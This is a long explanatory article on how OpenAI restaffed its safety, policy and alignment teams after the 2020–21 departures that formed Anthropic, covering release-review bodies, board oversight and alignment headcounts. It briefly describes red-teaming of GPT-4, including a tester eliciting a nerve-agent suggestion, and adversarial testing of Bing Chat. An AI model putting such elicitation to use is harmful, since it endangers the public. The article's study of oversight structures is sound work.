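# How OpenAI rebuilt its safety and policy teams after the Anthropic founders left in 2020 and 2021

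## Who left OpenAI and on what terms

Between December 2020 and early 2021, OpenAI lost its vice president of research, its vice president of safety and policy, its policy director, the head of its interpretability team and about half a dozen other researchers and engineers. Most of them founded or joined Anthropic, now one of OpenAI's main rivals. Paul Christiano, who led OpenAI's work on aligning language models, left separately in January 2021. OpenAI had to find new leaders for much of its safety work while it was taking on its first paying customers.

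OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory. Its stated aim was to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, for everyone's benefit. In 2019 it added a for-profit arm and took a $1 billion investment from Microsoft. In May 2020 it introduced GPT-3, a language model, which is a program that learns to predict the next word in a text. *Organizational update from OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2020), published at the end of that year, called GPT-3 the most powerful language model to date. It was large enough to write passable essays and simple computer code on request. Soon after introducing GPT-3, OpenAI began selling access to it through its first commercial product, an API that let other companies' software send text to the model and get text back.

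People at OpenAI used the word "safety" for several kinds of work. *Alignment* is research on making AI systems do what their developers and users intend. The company's main method was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of outputs, a second model learns to predict which they prefer, and the main model is trained to produce outputs that score well. *Interpretability* is research that explains a model's behaviour from its internal workings, for instance by finding what a single artificial neuron responds to. *Policy research* is in-house study of AI's social effects, misuse and governance, as distinct from public policy, a company's dealings with governments and legislators. *Product safety* covers the rules, filters, monitoring and enforcement that limit harm from systems customers already use. It was the newest of these functions at OpenAI because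 the company had no product before the summer of 2020.

### The leavers

In an update dated 29 December 2020, OpenAI announced that Dario Amodei, its vice president of research, was leaving after nearly five years. It said he and "a handful of OpenAI colleagues," whom it did not name, were planning a new project. Staff had heard this earlier in the month at an all-hands video meeting.

The journalist Kevin Roose published the fullest account of that meeting in The Atlantic on 29 September 2026. He had interviewed more than 150 people and obtained internal emails and chat logs for his book *The AGI Chronicles*, the subject of KLCC's *In 'The AGI Chronicles,' Kevin Roose details the feuds* (2026). *一场改变AI格局的决裂！OpenAI与Anthropic的隐秘恩怨往事*, a detailed Chinese summary of the article by 龙玥 (Long Yue), describes how Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, opened the meeting with research news, then handed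 over to Amodei. Amodei said calmly that he and six other leaders were resigning to start an AI organisation focused on safety. Shocked emoji filled the chat window, and people began to wonder who would train GPT-4 and who their new manager would be. Jack Clark, the policy director, typed "I love you all." The screens of the seven who were leaving then went black. OpenAI had removed them from the call, cut off their email and Slack accounts and locked their laptops remotely.

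The table lists the people whose departures are best attested, by the function they left behind.

| Function | Person | Role at OpenAI | Left | Destination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research leadership | Dario Amodei | Vice president of research | December 2020 | Anthropic, co-founder and chief executive |
| Building and scaling models | Tom Brown | Engineer, first author of the GPT-3 paper | December 2020 | Anthropic, co-founder |
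| Building and scaling models | Sam McCandlish | Researcher on scaling laws | December 2020 | Anthropic, co-founder |
| Building and scaling models | Jared Kaplan | Consultant on scaling laws, physics professor | Around December 2020 | Anthropic, co-founder |
| Building and scaling models | Ben Mann | Engineer on GPT-3 | Winter 2020–21 | Anthropic, founding team |
| Building and scaling models | Tom Henighan | Researcher on scaling laws | Winter 2020–21 | Anthropic |
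| Safety and policy | Daniela Amodei | Vice president of safety and policy | December 2020 | Anthropic, co-founder and president |
| Safety and policy | Jack Clark | Policy director | December 2020 | Anthropic, co-founder |
| Safety and policy | Amanda Askell | Researcher on the policy team | February 2021 | Anthropic |
| Safety and policy | Nicholas Joseph | Safety researcher | January 2021 | Anthropic |
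| Interpretability | Chris Olah | Head of the interpretability team | December 2020 | Anthropic, co-founder |

Some of these dates are approximate. Readers of an online forum compiled several of them at the time in a thread called *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI*. Clark and Olah had announced their own exits on Twitter. One commenter relayed a report that Brown, McCandlish, Henighan and Mann had also left, and another took the months for Daniela Amodei, Joseph and Askell from their LinkedIn profiles, which can easily be a few weeks off. Kaplan was never on staff, so his departure was the end of a consultancy. One other person in the thread, Jacob Jackson, left to work on his own project and did not go to Anthropic.

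More of the people in the table had built models than had worked on safety as such. Five of them, Kaplan, McCandlish, Henighan, Brown and Dario Amodei, co-wrote the January 2020 paper that set out scaling laws, the regularities that let researchers predict how much a model will improve with more data, more computing power and a larger size. OpenAI had based its research programme on those laws. Brown and Mann had also done much of the engineering for GPT-3. OpenAI was losing some of its best safety people and some of its best capability people, and the two groups often overlapped. Dario Amodei's teams had produced the scaling laws and pioneered RLHF, and he had wanted large language models partly so that there would be something worth aligning.

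Christiano, who had helped invent RLHF and ran the team that applied it to language models, left to do independent alignment research and did not join Anthropic. His departure still mattered as much to the rebuilding as any in the table. When Amodei's departure became public, one commenter in the forum thread wrote that the main uncertainty was what would happen to Christiano and his team. After Christiano announced that he had left, another commenter was "left wondering" what alignment research remained at OpenAI.

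Accounts differ on how many people left. OpenAI spoke of a handful, and Roose counts seven in the founding group. The highest figure comes from Keach Hagey's *Wall Street Journal* account of March 2026, which To Vima republished. Hagey counts the two Amodeis and "nearly a dozen other employees", so twelve or thirteen people. The share of staff who left can only be estimated, because OpenAI's announcement gave no headcount. Hagey puts the staff at 60 in 2017, and it had grown a good deal since. If OpenAI employed between 120 and 200 people at the end of 2020, thirteen departures would be between 6.5 and 11 percent of the company.

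The estimate for safety staff is little better than a guess. Five people in the table worked mainly on safety, policy or interpretability. Christiano makes six, and Dario Amodei arguably seven. If those functions together employed 20 to 40 people, OpenAI lost somewhere between 15 and 35 percent of them, though the figure depends heavily on whether one counts policy analysts or the engineers who screened API customers. The loss of leaders is clearer, since the heads of safety and policy, of interpretability and of language-model alignment all left within about two months. There was continuity only at the top of research, where Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had set the research direction jointly with Amodei, stayed.

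### The terms of the separation

During their last negotiations with Altman, the seven Anthropic founders prepared for their exit in a secret Slack channel called "BATNA", business-school shorthand for "best alternative to a negotiated agreement". *好多瓜！Altman与Dario闹掰内幕给我看爽了* (2026), another Chinese summary of Roose's article, published by 量子位 (QbitAI), reports that they were already discussing which researchers to bring along, where to find money and how many GPUs (the chips used to train AI models) they would need. They hired lawyers when it became clear that Altman would not meet their conditions. The participants called the exit talks "The Divorce". Hagey reports that Daniela Amodei led them.

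Both summaries give the same core terms. The leavers had a few weeks to recruit colleagues from OpenAI, and in return they agreed not to recruit its staff for the following year. They could take some internal research documents with them. Each side also signed a contract not to criticise the other in public. These terms come from Roose's reporting, and neither company has published the contracts.

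The recruiting window was probably the costliest part for OpenAI, at least in the short run. A few weeks sounds brief, but the founders went into it with their wish list already discussed, and the colleagues they approached had just watched much of the leadership resign on a video call. Askell's and Joseph's exits in January and February fit the pattern, though nobody has reported when either of them agreed to go. One thing limited the damage: the founders were not planning a large company. Amodei's founding vision was of a research lab of about 50 people, which could absorb only so many of OpenAI's staff. (It did not stay that size. On 19 November 2026, 钛媒体's *硅谷最昂贵的一场分手* reports, Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq and closed its first day worth about $1.27 trillion.)

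In exchange, OpenAI got a date after which it could expect departures to Anthropic to stop. Managers could then see who was left, reassign work and hire without a well-informed competitor constantly trying to recruit their remaining researchers. The protection would have run until about the start of 2022, but it was limited. In QbitAI's version, the ban applied to active recruiting, so an OpenAI employee who wrote to Anthropic unprompted would presumably not have breached it. California law also voids most contracts that keep workers from joining a competitor. It is unclear whether OpenAI had to hold back in turn. QbitAI describes the talks as covering how long the two sides could not poach from each other, but mentions only Anthropic's obligation in the agreement itself. Anthropic continued to attract OpenAI staff after the truce ended. In a later comment on the forum thread, someone estimated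 that 90 percent of the people discussed there were by then working for Anthropic.

The documents mattered more to OpenAI's competitive position than to its ability to rebuild, since copying a memo leaves the original in place. OpenAI kept GPT-3, the API and its customers, the training data, the code and access to Microsoft's computing power. The founders, according to Long Yue, held their first company meeting a few hours after the lockout with no work computers, GPUs or data. But the people who had written the memos were no longer at OpenAI to explain what they meant. Fast-moving laboratories tend to document that kind of knowledge thinly, and a contract about files does not preserve it.

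The mutual non-disparagement agreement limited what outsiders could learn. It spared OpenAI public criticism from its former safety leaders in 2021, when it needed to recruit new safety researchers, and it spared Anthropic a public account of its founders' conduct. It also made it harder for anyone to judge whether OpenAI had a problem that new hires ought to know about. For several years the leavers' public explanations were very mild. The agreement is a likely reason, though politeness and a wish to stay on good working terms with a powerful company in the same field might have had much the same effect. The agreement at least bound both sides, unlike the exit contracts of 2024, which, according to the journalist Kelsey Piper, quoted by Willison (2024), bound departing employees for life and put their vested equity at stake.

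### Why they left

What OpenAI needed to fix depends on why the Anthropic founders left. If they left because OpenAI was neglecting safety research, hiring more safety researchers would partly fix the problem. If they left because they thought Altman was dishonest, hiring would not help. If the quarrel was largely about who ran what, their departure may have settled it.

In December 2020, OpenAI attributed the departures to a difference of emphasis, saying the new project would "probably focus less on product development and more on research". The company also printed Amodei's friendly parting words to the staff, in which he said that the two sides shared the goal of safe AGI. Altman wrote that OpenAI's focus on research, "especially in the area of safety", had "never been stronger". All of this appeared in a press statement, in the month when the two sides were parting under an agreement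 not to criticise each other, though none of it was obviously false.

The first outside accounts linked the split to money. In May 2021 the Financial Times, citing two people familiar with the split, attributed it to differences over OpenAI's direction after the Microsoft investment, in a passage preserved in Matuschak's *Anthropic AI*. The founders described their reasons in positive but vague terms. Daniela Amodei said in a 2022 interview that they had wanted to gather a group for a "focused" research bet on steerable, interpretable and reliable AI. By 2023, the stated reason was that Dario Amodei had wanted to build a more trusted model, according to Fortune's *Anthropic’s CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI*.

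The journalist Karen Hao gives a blunter account in *Gods and Demons* (2025), a chapter of her book *Empire of AI*. She writes that the Anthropic founders "fundamentally disagreed" with Altman and other executives about how seriously to take the possibility of AI devastating civilisation. There is decent evidence for this safety explanation. As early as 2019, Amodei wrote to colleagues that OpenAI's progress on safety might be temporary and that commercial pressure could override it, according to QbitAI. His last conditions for staying included a veto for the safety team over new releases. In his final weeks he wrote a long memo contrasting "market companies", which try to improve the world by selling useful products, with "public-good companies", which do safety research and deal with the dangers of AGI. He argued that the ideal mix was 75 percent public good and 25 percent market. Many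 employees took the exit as a rebuke of Altman's approach, according to a June 2026 Reuters article that Daily Sabah ran as *Anthropic vs. OpenAI*.

There is reason to doubt that the founders left only over safety. Amodei had led the push to make GPT-3 as large as possible, which is odd for someone worried mainly about the speed of AI development. He would have replied that a careful laboratory needs to be ahead to have time to be careful. Some of his colleagues rejected this argument, or at least resented how he used it. One told Roose that Amodei tended to declare a course of action morally right, and that "because safety" had become a shortcut to winning any argument.

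All the recent accounts describe distrust of Altman. By 2020 Amodei was keeping a record of times he thought Altman had misled him, and Long Yue's summary includes several. During the private test of GPT-3, Amodei asked for the list of approved customers, received one, and later said he had found a longer list that Altman had not mentioned. In the Microsoft negotiations, he wanted to protect a promise in OpenAI's charter to stop competing with any safer project that came close to AGI and start helping it. He insisted that Microsoft have no power to block a future sale of OpenAI, because a sale was the most likely way to keep that promise. Altman told him that Microsoft had refused. Amodei came to believe that Altman had either conceded the point to close the deal or never raised it. Hagey adds that in 2018 Altman promised Amodei that two other leaders, Sutskever and OpenAI's president Greg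 Brockman, would not be in charge. Amodei then learned that Altman had also told those two they could fire him if he did a bad job.

Hao connects this distrust to Amodei's worry about safety. In her reading, Altman's conduct alarmed Amodei more than ordinary executive manoeuvring would have, because Amodei thought the technology could decide the fate of humanity. That plausibly explains why a fairly small set of incidents troubled him so much. It also means that leaving over Altman can't be neatly separated from leaving over safety, since Amodei saw Altman's conduct as a safety problem.

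Hagey focuses mostly on power and credit, and her details are hard to dismiss. Dario Amodei did not want Brockman involved in the language-model project, and Daniela Amodei, who was co-leading it, offered to step down rather than let him in. Dario felt that Altman played down his contributions, and was angry to learn that Altman and Brockman were going to meet Barack Obama without him. In November 2019 Altman told the board that Dario would become vice president of research, report directly to him and get the same publicity as Brockman and Sutskever, and that Dario had agreed not to disparage projects other people wanted to back. The truce lasted a few months, until Altman accused both Amodeis at a meeting of encouraging colleagues to send the board bad reviews of him. They denied it, and the meeting ended in shouting. In the spring of 2020 the executives reviewed one another in writing,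 and Brockman accused Daniela of abusing her power to create bureaucratic processes that got her what she wanted. Altman, who saw the review beforehand, called it "tough but fair".

Roose and Hagey report different final sticking points. In summaries of Roose's article, the main one is the safety team's veto over releases. Hagey reports that Altman went to Amodei's house to ask him to stay, and that Amodei insisted on reporting directly to the board and said he could not work with Brockman. These accounts can both be true. By late 2020 the two camps had stopped trusting each other, so a veto or a direct line to the board could seem like a safety measure to one side and a power grab to the other.

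OpenAI has responded to some of these claims. The most serious is that Brockman and Sutskever proposed in 2017 to raise money by auctioning rights to future AGI to governments, according to Roose. Hagey reports that the buyers would have been the nuclear powers on the UN Security Council, and that Amodei thought the idea "tantamount to treason". An OpenAI spokesperson told The Atlantic that the company had briefly considered becoming an international collaboration but had never considered selling AGI to any country. Altman said he did not remember the dispute over the Microsoft clause, which leaves Amodei's version neither contradicted nor corroborated. Both companies declined to comment when Reuters asked about the two chief executives' rivalry. Long Yue writes that OpenAI employees privately describe the Amodeis as hungry for power and fond of displaying their virtue. Amodei called OpenAI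 "mendacious" in a Slack post to his own staff in early 2026, and added that he had often seen the same pattern of behaviour from Altman.

Documents written at the time deserve more weight than memories that surfaced five years later from people who now run competing companies. The documents support a mixed explanation. Amodei's 2019 email about commercial pressure is about safety, while Altman's email to the board that November is about rank and publicity. New alignment researchers could help address the safety complaint, but not the demand to answer to the board instead of to Altman. With Amodei gone, OpenAI no longer had to decide whether its head of research should have that independence.

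## Who took charge of safety and release decisions

Much of the departing staff's authority went to Mira Murati. When OpenAI announced Dario Amodei's departure on 29 December 2020, it also made Murati senior vice president of research, product and partnerships. In the same statement, Altman called making AI safer "a key part" of her new role. Murati had been one of OpenAI's leaders since about 2018 and had run the launch of the API. She was also involved in the disputes that led to the split. According to QbitAI, Daniela Amodei clashed with her and Brockman several times over safety.

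Nobody appears to have inherited Daniela Amodei's title of vice president of safety and policy. OpenAI's December statement mentioned neither her nor her post. In May 2022, *OpenAI leadership team update* (Altman, 2022) announced new jobs for four executives. Brockman became president and concentrated on training the company's flagship models, Brad Lightcap became chief operating officer, Chris Clark took charge of the nonprofit parent, and Murati became chief technology officer. Altman did not list safety among anyone's duties. Jan Leike had arrived in 2021 to lead alignment research, which is a different job from deciding what the company may release.

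In November 2023 OpenAI described Murati as the leader of its "research, product, and safety functions" (OpenAI, 2023). The directors published that description on the day they made her interim chief executive, so they had a reason to make her experience sound broad, but it fits what Altman had said about her job three years earlier.

Before the split, an executive in charge of safety could oppose a launch without also being responsible for its success. Afterwards Murati had to weigh safety against the launch herself, and if she overruled a safety concern, Altman would hear of it only if someone bypassed her. OpenAI presented the change as an improvement that would bring closer "integration of research, product, and safety". Murati said that putting the models into products carefully would let the company "gain experience with safe deployment". She also promised that OpenAI would keep publishing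 research on AI's impact independent of its immediate product goals.

Under the old arrangement, the safety side did not have firm control over releases either. Long Yue writes that in 2020 Altman met the rapper Kanye West and proposed letting him into the private test of GPT-3. West had recently posted a video in which he appeared to urinate on a Grammy trophy. Jack Clark objected and stopped the plan, but he seems to have done so by persuasion, since the accounts mention no rule that gave him the final decision. The longer list of GPT-3 customers made Amodei suspect that managers had bypassed the approval process altogether.

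### The veto that OpenAI refused

Amodei would stay only if a safety team under his leadership had a formal veto over releases. OpenAI refused, and the talks broke down.

Long Yue reports that Amodei thought Altman would probably refuse and hoped to push him into a compromise. OpenAI's refusal is weaker evidence about its attitude to safety than it first appears, because Altman was rejecting a rival's opening proposal.

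The demand covered releases but not training. This fits Hao's account in *Gods and Demons* that Amodei wanted to speed up the development of AI while holding back its adoption. With a veto, he could have built GPT-4 and then decided whether anyone outside the company would use it. Altman would have had to hand control of OpenAI's only commercial product to someone who no longer trusted him.

The power to stop launches would have been harder still to accept alongside the other demand, that Dario Amodei report directly to the board. Hagey notes that Holden Karnofsky, a board member, was married to Amodei's sister Daniela. Amodei would therefore have answered for his use of that power to a group that included his brother-in-law. Even an executive who cared a good deal about safety might have refused that arrangement.

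OpenAI could have given the veto to someone other than Amodei, or let the safety team delay a launch until the directors had voted on it. Neither QbitAI nor Long Yue reports that it offered such a compromise. After the seven founders left, nobody inside OpenAI is known to have held the kind of veto Amodei wanted, and the company's next check on releases involved Microsoft.

### From proposal to launch

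Between 2021 and 2023, the research and product teams that developed and proposed a release worked under Murati. For the most capable models, a second body then reviewed the proposal. This was the Deployment Safety Board, which OpenAI and Microsoft ran jointly. (It is a different body from OpenAI's board of directors, and "the safety board" here always means the joint one.)

Microsoft's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023), a statement to the British government, gives the fullest public description of the safety board's procedures, which OpenAI and Microsoft set up in 2021. The companies agreed on capability thresholds, and a model that crossed them had to be reviewed before its first release or before either company built it into a product. Staff then documented how they had identified, measured and reduced the model's risks, including through adversarial testing and, where appropriate,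 third-party evaluations. The review also looked for capabilities that the developers had not known about. Microsoft then ran its own review of the model as part of a finished product, with filters and other safeguards in place.

GPT-4 went through this process. OpenAI also hired about 50 outside academics and experts to spend six months of 2022 trying to break the model, according to the Financial Times' *OpenAI's red team* (2023). Andrew White, a chemical engineer at the University of Rochester, used GPT-4 to suggest a new nerve agent, then connected the model to outside sources such as scientific papers and a directory of chemical manufacturers. The testers' job was to find such problems, and the companies decided what to do with their findings.

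Who could block a release is much less clear. Microsoft's description of the safety board covers what triggered a review and the paperwork involved, but not who sat on the board, how its members voted or whether Altman could overrule them. Both companies also stood to earn money from a release, and Microsoft, an investor in OpenAI, wanted the models for its own products. Still, the review made the launch of a powerful model depend on more than the judgment of OpenAI's product managers, and the companies introduced it before any regulator required one.

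The quality of the safety board's work was uneven. Helen Toner, an OpenAI director at the time, later described its methods as becoming "somewhat less slapdash" over the years. Lopatto (2026) reported the remark in a live blog for The Verge when lawyers played Toner's recorded testimony in court.

### The test in India

The safety board could review only what the companies brought to it. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an excerpt from Hagey's book on OpenAI, Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India before the safety board had approved the test, and Altman did not tell OpenAI's directors. In the winter of 2022, Altman had also told the directors that the safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, but Toner later learned that it had approved only one.

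This has some independent support. Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?* quotes Hao's reporting that Altman "had not been forthcoming" about matters including a breach of the safety board's protocols. A 2026 TechCrunch article, *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*, describes the deployment in India as one of the red flags that led the directors to dismiss Altman in 2023.

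Tasha McCauley, another director at the time, gave a somewhat different account in her testimony. She said that the model was GPT-4 Turbo, and that Altman had wrongly said OpenAI's legal department saw no need for a safety review before the model's launch in India. OpenAI introduced GPT-4 Turbo only in November 2023, months after GPT-4. Either there were two incidents or someone has confused the two models.

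McCauley and Toner testified in a lawsuit filed in 2024 by Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders. He accused Altman, Brockman, OpenAI and Microsoft of betraying the nonprofit's mission. At the trial, his lawyers used testimony from former OpenAI figures to attack Altman's credibility, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). Both women had also voted to dismiss Altman, so their view of his motives deserves somewhat less weight. But Hagey had reported the India test well before the trial, so the evidence for it does not depend on their testimony.

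In Hagey's account, Microsoft ran the test. Even a very independent safety executive at OpenAI might not have prevented it, because Microsoft had the model and could release it to users. Microsoft also added a chatbot based on the unreleased GPT-4 to its search engine, Bing, after OpenAI warned it about the risks, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI*. In its own account of the launch, Microsoft stresses extensive testing with OpenAI, many further rounds of testing on the product and a limited preview. The two accounts are compatible, since Microsoft could have tested the chatbot at length and still released it despite OpenAI's warnings.

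### The directors

OpenAI's nonprofit board had formal authority over everyone at the company, including Sam Altman, the chief executive. Because it could dismiss him, it was the only body that could in principle stop any release.

The board's membership changed soon after the split. Karnofsky ran Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, and had a clear conflict of interest once his wife was president of a competing laboratory. He seems to have left in 2021, and Toner, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, seems to have joined that year. The change is more certain than its date, because Toner was a director by the time of the dispute over the GPT-4 enhancements, and OpenAI's November 2023 list of directors includes her but not him.

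Toner found out what the safety board had really approved, so if Altman had expected an easier relationship with a board that no longer included a relative of the Amodeis, he was wrong about her. Toner, McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora, were the three independent directors, and none of them held equity in the company. By late 2023 company executives held the other three seats: Altman, Sutskever and Brockman, who was chairman. The independent directors needed one of them to form a majority.

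The directors also depended on Altman for information. *AI companies are competing for talent with more than pay packages* (Lazzaro, 2024) reports Toner's claims that he gave the board no advance notice of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 and that he gave the directors misleading information. In Altman's defence, OpenAI staff thought of ChatGPT as a modest research preview, and few boards expect to hear about every product. It is unclear whether the joint safety board reviewed ChatGPT, but if Toner is right about the lack of notice, the directors had no chance to stop the launch.

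On 17 November 2023 the directors dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them and that this had hindered their work. Sutskever and Murati had both complained about how he managed the company. Murati was in charge of products, so her complaints suggest that executives in that role don't always side with the people who want to ship. The directors chose her to replace Altman temporarily, but he returned within days.

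A month later OpenAI published new rules. A Safety Advisory Group, with members from across the company, would review reports on the risks of its most advanced models. Tong reported for Reuters, in *OpenAI outlines AI safety plan, allowing board to reverse decisions*, that the company's leaders would decide on releases and the directors could reverse those decisions. According to the wording ETV Bharat quotes, the group would send its reports to the leaders and the directors "concurrently". This addressed a weakness, since the directors would no longer have to rely on the chief executive to tell them what the reviewers had found.

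Three years after Amodei asked for a veto, OpenAI had given one in writing to its directors, while the safety reviewers could only advise. According to OpenAI (2025), the advisory group was still making recommendations to the leadership in early 2025, and by then a committee of directors also oversaw major releases.

### Integration and separation

OpenAI argued for putting safety and products under one executive on the grounds that people learn how a system fails by watching others use it. Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice president, made the same argument in 2023, saying, "You can't build the perfect product in a lab". The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence* quotes him to criticise the idea, and contrasts it with keeping products in the laboratory until developers have fully tested them and made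 them safe.

Decent evidence suggests that Mehdi was at least partly right. After Microsoft released Bing Chat, testers from different regions and backgrounds kept attacking it, and engineers added the testers' findings to the data used to improve the system. When the preview revealed new kinds of failure, the engineers expanded their measurements to cover them and repeated the measurements each time the product changed. They also limited the number of exchanges in a session because the chatbot tended to drift in long conversations. Laboratory work could have produced some of this, but a few dozen testers can't reproduce what a very large number of users will try.

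David Robinson, who says he led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for major launches, rejected what the company calls "iterative deployment" when he resigned in October 2026. *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) quotes an essay in which he called the practice trial and error and argued that it "guarantees periodic failures" that grow in scale as the systems become more capable. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he wants AI laboratories to operate more like nuclear plants. OpenAI replied that it continues to improve its safety measures.

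Robinson's argument is stronger for the models of 2026 than for those of 2021. When GPT-3 failed, it usually produced a false or offensive paragraph, and OpenAI could correct the problem. Learning from mistakes is reasonable only while the mistakes are small enough to recover from, so Murati's plan of December 2020 was easier to defend at the time than it would be now. But the plan had no obvious point at which OpenAI would have to stop working that way.

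A company can also learn from how people use its product without giving one person both jobs. Safety staff can sit beside product engineers and study the same complaints and logs while someone else decides whether the product is ready. In 2020 OpenAI brought the staff closer together and made one person responsible for both areas. Murati's argument supports the first change much more than the second.

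The best argument for the merger is that separate safety officials can become obstructive. They take the blame for a bad launch and get no credit for a good one, so it is safer for them to refuse a launch. Brockman had accused Daniela Amodei of something like this when he complained about her bureaucratic processes. An executive responsible for both the product and its safety at least has to take the drawbacks of delay seriously. Under Murati, OpenAI still gave outside experts six months to attack GPT-4.

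Murati's double role did not obviously cause any of the known failures of these years, so they do not settle the matter. Microsoft ran the test in India and went ahead with Bing, and Altman left the directors uninformed. A separate vice president of safety might have told the directors sooner, if she had been free to speak to them without going through Altman. She would still have had poor tools. Toner testified that building AI models is "more like alchemy than chemistry", which Lopatto took to mean that there is no clear-cut way to test them for safety. With tests that rough, a veto would mostly have let its holder insist on more time.

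## How the alignment team was restaffed

Anthropic's founders included the executives who had overseen OpenAI's main alignment team, but none of the team's members went with them. The team, then called Reflection, had seven people in the autumn of 2020, when Paul Christiano advertised for one or two more in *Hiring engineers and researchers to help align GPT-3* (Christiano, 2020). He had money for more staff but lacked excellent researchers and engineers who were keen to work on alignment.

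Most of the work Christiano described was machine-learning engineering. Staff wrote code to train large language models in new ways, worked out why a model was learning badly, and ran the system that collected judgments from about 70 people. One to three people maintained most of the team's code, so a single resignation could leave part of it with nobody who understood it. But Christiano expected that code to serve as a base for only six to twelve months, so much of what a departing engineer knew would have been out of date within a year anyway.

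### Who was left in January 2021

After Christiano left, a new leader would have found between four and six experienced people. Jacob Hilton's *Common misconceptions about OpenAI*, which he published in August 2022 while working there, reports that four of the team's original seven members were still at the company and that none was at Anthropic. So two others besides Christiano had left within about twenty months, though it isn't clear when. Long Ouyang, Jeff Wu and Ryan Lowe were among those who stayed on for a time. They had co-written the team's 2020 paper on summarising text, and they also co-wrote InstructGPT, the 2022 paper in which OpenAI applied RLHF to GPT-3.

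Christiano had never meant to run the team for long. He explained in *AMA*, an online question-and-answer session in spring 2021, that he managed it only because Geoffrey Irving had left, and that he would probably have gone back to theoretical work sooner otherwise. He also said it was "not a complete coincidence" that he left when others did, because many of the colleagues he used to talk to had gone and he had less reason to stay. OpenAI was reorganising its safety work anyway, and he felt it was a good time to change the team's management, though he allowed that this might have been a rationalisation. Even without the split, OpenAI would probably have needed a new head of alignment before long.

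### Jan Leike

When a forum reader wondered in *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI* what alignment research remained at OpenAI, another commenter replied that Jan Leike had recently joined and would lead the alignment team.

Leike came from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London. He had a doctorate in the theory of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, and had spent a short time at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. According to AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, a podcast interview from July 2023, he worked on RLHF and recursive reward modelling during four years at DeepMind. Recursive reward modelling extends RLHF. People train an AI assistant on human feedback, then use it to help them judge work they could not assess alone, done by a more capable system. In principle they can repeat this step, with each generation of assistants helping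 them supervise the next.

Leike was an outsider, but he had close ties to the team he was taking over. In 2017 he had co-written the paper that brought RLHF into modern deep learning, and his co-authors included Christiano, Tom Brown and Dario Amodei. By late 2020 Reflection was spending about 60 percent of its effort on tasks too hard for people to judge unaided. It used weaker models, which worked on short passages, to help oversee a stronger one that summarised long texts. Leike had been proposing a similar approach at DeepMind, so he could take over the research without redirecting it.

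OpenAI hired Jan Leike to lead alignment research, and by the end of April 2021 Christiano, writing from outside the company, described the team as continuing under him. OpenAI later renamed the Reflection team the Alignment team. In 2022 it had two halves. "Practical alignment" was responsible for the company's most capable existing models and worked heavily on GPT-4, while "scalable alignment" studied problems that would appear only in later systems. In his Foresight Institute biography, Leike says he developed OpenAI's approach to alignment research. That fits Hilton's description of a company where executives controlled staff and resources but left most research directions to the researchers.

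It is unclear whom Leike reported to. Murati was formally in charge of research from December 2020, so he probably reported to her, directly or through another research manager. His job was narrower than Daniela Amodei's had been, because it did not include policy.

### Headcount from 2020 to 2023

Most figures for the team's size come from Hilton and from two interviews Leike gave in the summer of 2023, one with AXRP and one with 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice to people who want to do good with their work.

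| Date | People | Who is included | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2020 | 7 | The Reflection team | Christiano's advertisement |
| Mid-2021 | 3 to 5 | People working on RLHF, from Leike's memory | 80,000 Hours |
| August 2022 | About 30 | Alignment researchers, loosely defined | Hilton |
| Summer 2023 | About 20 | The Superalignment team | AXRP |
| Summer 2023 | Probably more than 100 | Everyone at OpenAI working on alignment, including all RLHF work | 80,000 Hours |

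The team seems to have been smallest in 2021, when Leike guessed it had "three people doing RLHF, or five, I don't know". He may have left out colleagues on other alignment projects, but his guess fits a team that had lost its leader and perhaps two other members and had only begun to hire.

The rise from seven to thirty in under two years probably overstates the growth in alignment research, because the two figures cover different groups. Christiano counted one team, while Hilton sorted every researcher in the company into capabilities, alignment or policy, and would have included people on other teams who worked mainly on alignment. In late 2020 a count like Hilton's would have included Chris Olah's interpretability group and some safety researchers elsewhere in the company. If that count had been between 12 and 20, which is a guess, the number of alignment researchers grew by a factor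 of 1.5 to 2.5, which more than made up for the departures.

Hilton also reports about 100 capabilities researchers and 15 policy researchers, and says researchers made up around half the organisation. By those figures, about one in five researchers and one in ten employees worked on alignment. He thought the share should be higher.

The alignment team's apparent fall to 20 people in 2023 was due to a reorganisation. After ChatGPT succeeded in late 2022, OpenAI needed a great deal of RLHF work to make the model a good product, and Leike told AXRP that the alignment team was never the place for it. Other teams took over practical alignment. The half of the team working on scalable alignment became the core of Superalignment, the team OpenAI announced in July 2023 to align AI more capable than people. Leike expected it to have perhaps 30 members by the end of the year and thought it unlikely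 to pass 100 within four years.

The number of alignment researchers OpenAI had by then depends on whether the product teams are counted. Leike included them when he said that alignment had "ramped up a lot". They were using a method that alignment researchers had invented, and a model that does what its users ask is better aligned. But a product team stops when the product is good enough to sell, and many of Christiano's and the Amodeis' worries were about systems that did not exist yet. The figure of 20, which excludes the product teams, is therefore more useful for judging whether OpenAI replaced the researchers it lost.

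### Where the new people came from

If all four remaining members of Reflection were still working on alignment in August 2022, they made up about 13 percent of the thirty people. The rest were transfers or new hires, but nobody has published how many there were of each.

Some people already at OpenAI moved into alignment work. In spring 2021, Christiano already knew of other efforts there similar to his old team's. John Schulman, a co-founder known for his work on reinforcement learning, was an author of InstructGPT. Hilton wrote in August 2022 that Sutskever had recently begun to spend half his time on safety. Author lists are a poor guide to who moved permanently, though. InstructGPT has twenty authors, including product managers and policy researchers who had helped, as well as Christiano and Amanda Askell, who had left OpenAI a year before the paper came out.

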